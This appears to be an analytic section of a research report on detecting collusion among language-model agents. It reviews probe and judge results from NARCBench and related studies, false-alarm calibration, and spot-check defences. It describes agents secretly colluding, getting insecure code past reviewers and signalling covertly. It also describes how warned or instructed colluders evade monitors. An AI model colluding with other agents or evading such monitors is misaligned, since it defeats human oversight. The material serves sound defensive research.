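In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks in which two of four agents secretly collude. They trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on other tasks. Some of these involved sabotage or manipulation, such as getting insecure code past reviewers. In another, a blackjack player counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through casual conversation.

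With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs, the best method for the model Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusion in the sabotage and manipulation tasks and all of it in blackjack. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* points out that each set of tasks has at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate means no false alarms. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The same paper re-analysed the benchmark's released data for the sabotage and manipulation tasks and found that the best method for each model caught only 17% to 23% of collusion.

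Rose and colleagues also asked language models to judge the blackjack conversations. The table shows error rates calculated from their counts for 20 honest and 20 colluding games.

| Judge and information in its prompt | α | β | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instruction | 0% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B, description of the cheating | 0% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Gemma-4 31B, general instruction | 95% | 0% | 0.05 |
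| Claude Sonnet 5, general instruction | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description of the cheating | 45% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples from committee discussions | 0% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description and examples of the cheating | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 went from useless to perfect when only its prompt changed, so a designer should measure a spotter together with its instructions and repeat the trial if they change. The perfect result also required examples of the kind of cheating the judge was looking for, which a designer may not have. Twenty honest games are too few to establish a low α, because seeing no false alarms in 20 games is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

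*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* provides much more data, with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In each committee run, three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote between two options. The colluders have private instructions to push the worse option. The main experiments use the model Qwen3-14B, and others repeat the committee task with Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The honest runs include difficult cases, such as agents that coordinate privately for a good reason and agents that refuse an instruction to collude.

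Its strongest probe caught 86% of committee collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm setting. At 0.1% it caught 70%, although that threshold is based on only four false alarms in 3,894 honest runs. When the probe ran as a live alarm during the discussion at the 1% setting, it caught 93% of attempts and flagged 0.8% of honest runs.

The probe achieved these results mostly by detecting that an agent had received the instruction to collude. In the normal setting, it ranked colluders above refusers almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe scored a random colluder above a random refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instruction but neither privately agreed to collude nor voted for the target. The detector with 45%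 recall, mentioned earlier, was trained on agents that chose for themselves whether to collude, so its score depends more on that decision.

The measured α therefore depends heavily on which honest agents the trial includes. The same study rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. The rebuilt detector flagged 88% of colluders, but also 19% of ordinary honest agents, 76% of honest coordinators and 85% of refusers. Youden's index is 0.69 for a trial with ordinary honest agents, 0.12 with coordinators and 0.03 with refusers.

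Human checkers can have similar trouble. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that one threshold flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. They estimate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of flags at a similar threshold would be correct.

### When a threshold stops working

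A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while honest agents' scores remain similar to those used to set it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that the usual calibration missed its target rate when instructions used wordings absent from the probe's training data, because honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected. Setting the threshold on a wording held back from training largely solved this, with actual rates of 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%. Recall was 86%.

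Moving the probe between committee discussions and code reviews raised a 1% false-alarm rate to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. The probe still ranked collusion attempts above honest runs almost perfectly, so a designer who checked only the ranking would miss the increase. In the two-stage defence, over 60 rounds with honest majorities, these higher rates would raise the chance of wrongly excluding at least one group from 45% to 78% or 91%.

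The shift was larger when the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the model's weights instead of putting it in the prompt. At its old 1% threshold, the strongest probe flagged every run with colluders but also 21% to 28% of comparison runs without them. The detector trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test, but it flagged only 14% of the runs with colluders.

Scores can also shift downwards. When the researchers warned all agents about the monitor, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and when they also told colluders to evade it, recall fell to 55%. False alarms dropped almost to zero, so the threshold was now too high, and resetting it recovered much of the loss. Rose and colleagues report that Das and colleagues found something similar: warned colluders could be much harder to catch at a fixed threshold, even though the probe still ranked agents well.

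Recalibration requires runs known to be honest, but not examples of collusion. Runs from a pool that may contain colluders are not safe to use. If 2% of the supposedly honest runs contain collusion and those runs score highest, a threshold set to flag 1% of the pool would miss about half of them. Running trusted agents on the new task avoids this problem.

### Using these figures for a spot-check defence

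Most of these rates are for whole runs and need converting into rates per agent. If a committee has five honest agents and any one of them can set off the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run corresponds to 0.2% per agent, assuming their scores are independent. Miss rates are higher per agent than per run. If a detector misses 14% of runs with two colluders, and catching either one is enough, it misses each colluder √0.14, or 37%, of the time, again assuming independence. Colluders with the same instruction probably get similar scores, so the true miss rate per colluder, β, is likely to be between 14% and 37%.

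The studies do not measure how often colluders recognise a test, so even after this conversion the figures leave out the main source of misses in a spot check. A probe does not rely on the agent's answer, so it may catch an agent that recognises every test, but it needs access to the model's activations, which many designers do not have.

The colluders also differ, in that almost all of them collude because they were instructed to or because researchers trained them to. Probes do much worse on collusion that arises without either. In one such setting, where agents approved work they could not properly check, Rose and colleagues found that three of their five methods did no better than chance. The best method ranked a random collusive round above a random honest one 73% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or simply shown poor judgement,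 so it is unclear what counts as a miss.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested its own probe on other runs of unprompted collusion and found it did no better than chance. A simple word-based classifier did well on those runs because the agents discussed the collusion openly. In the runs that Rose and colleagues examined, agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of 229 cases, so a word-based classifier would probably do much worse there.

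Finally, no agent in these experiments risked permanent exclusion, and colluders that face that penalty may try harder to avoid detection. Changing the prompt alone cut recall to 55%, and agents trained to defeat a detector could lower it further.

The figures are therefore better used as ranges for testing a design than as values of α and β. A reasonable simulation would include false-alarm rates two to four times the intended rate and miss rates from about 15% to over 90%. Before using the defence, a designer would still need to measure both checks on the real tasks, with the same spotters, prompts and mix of honest agents, and with planted colluders told what they lose if a spotter flags them.
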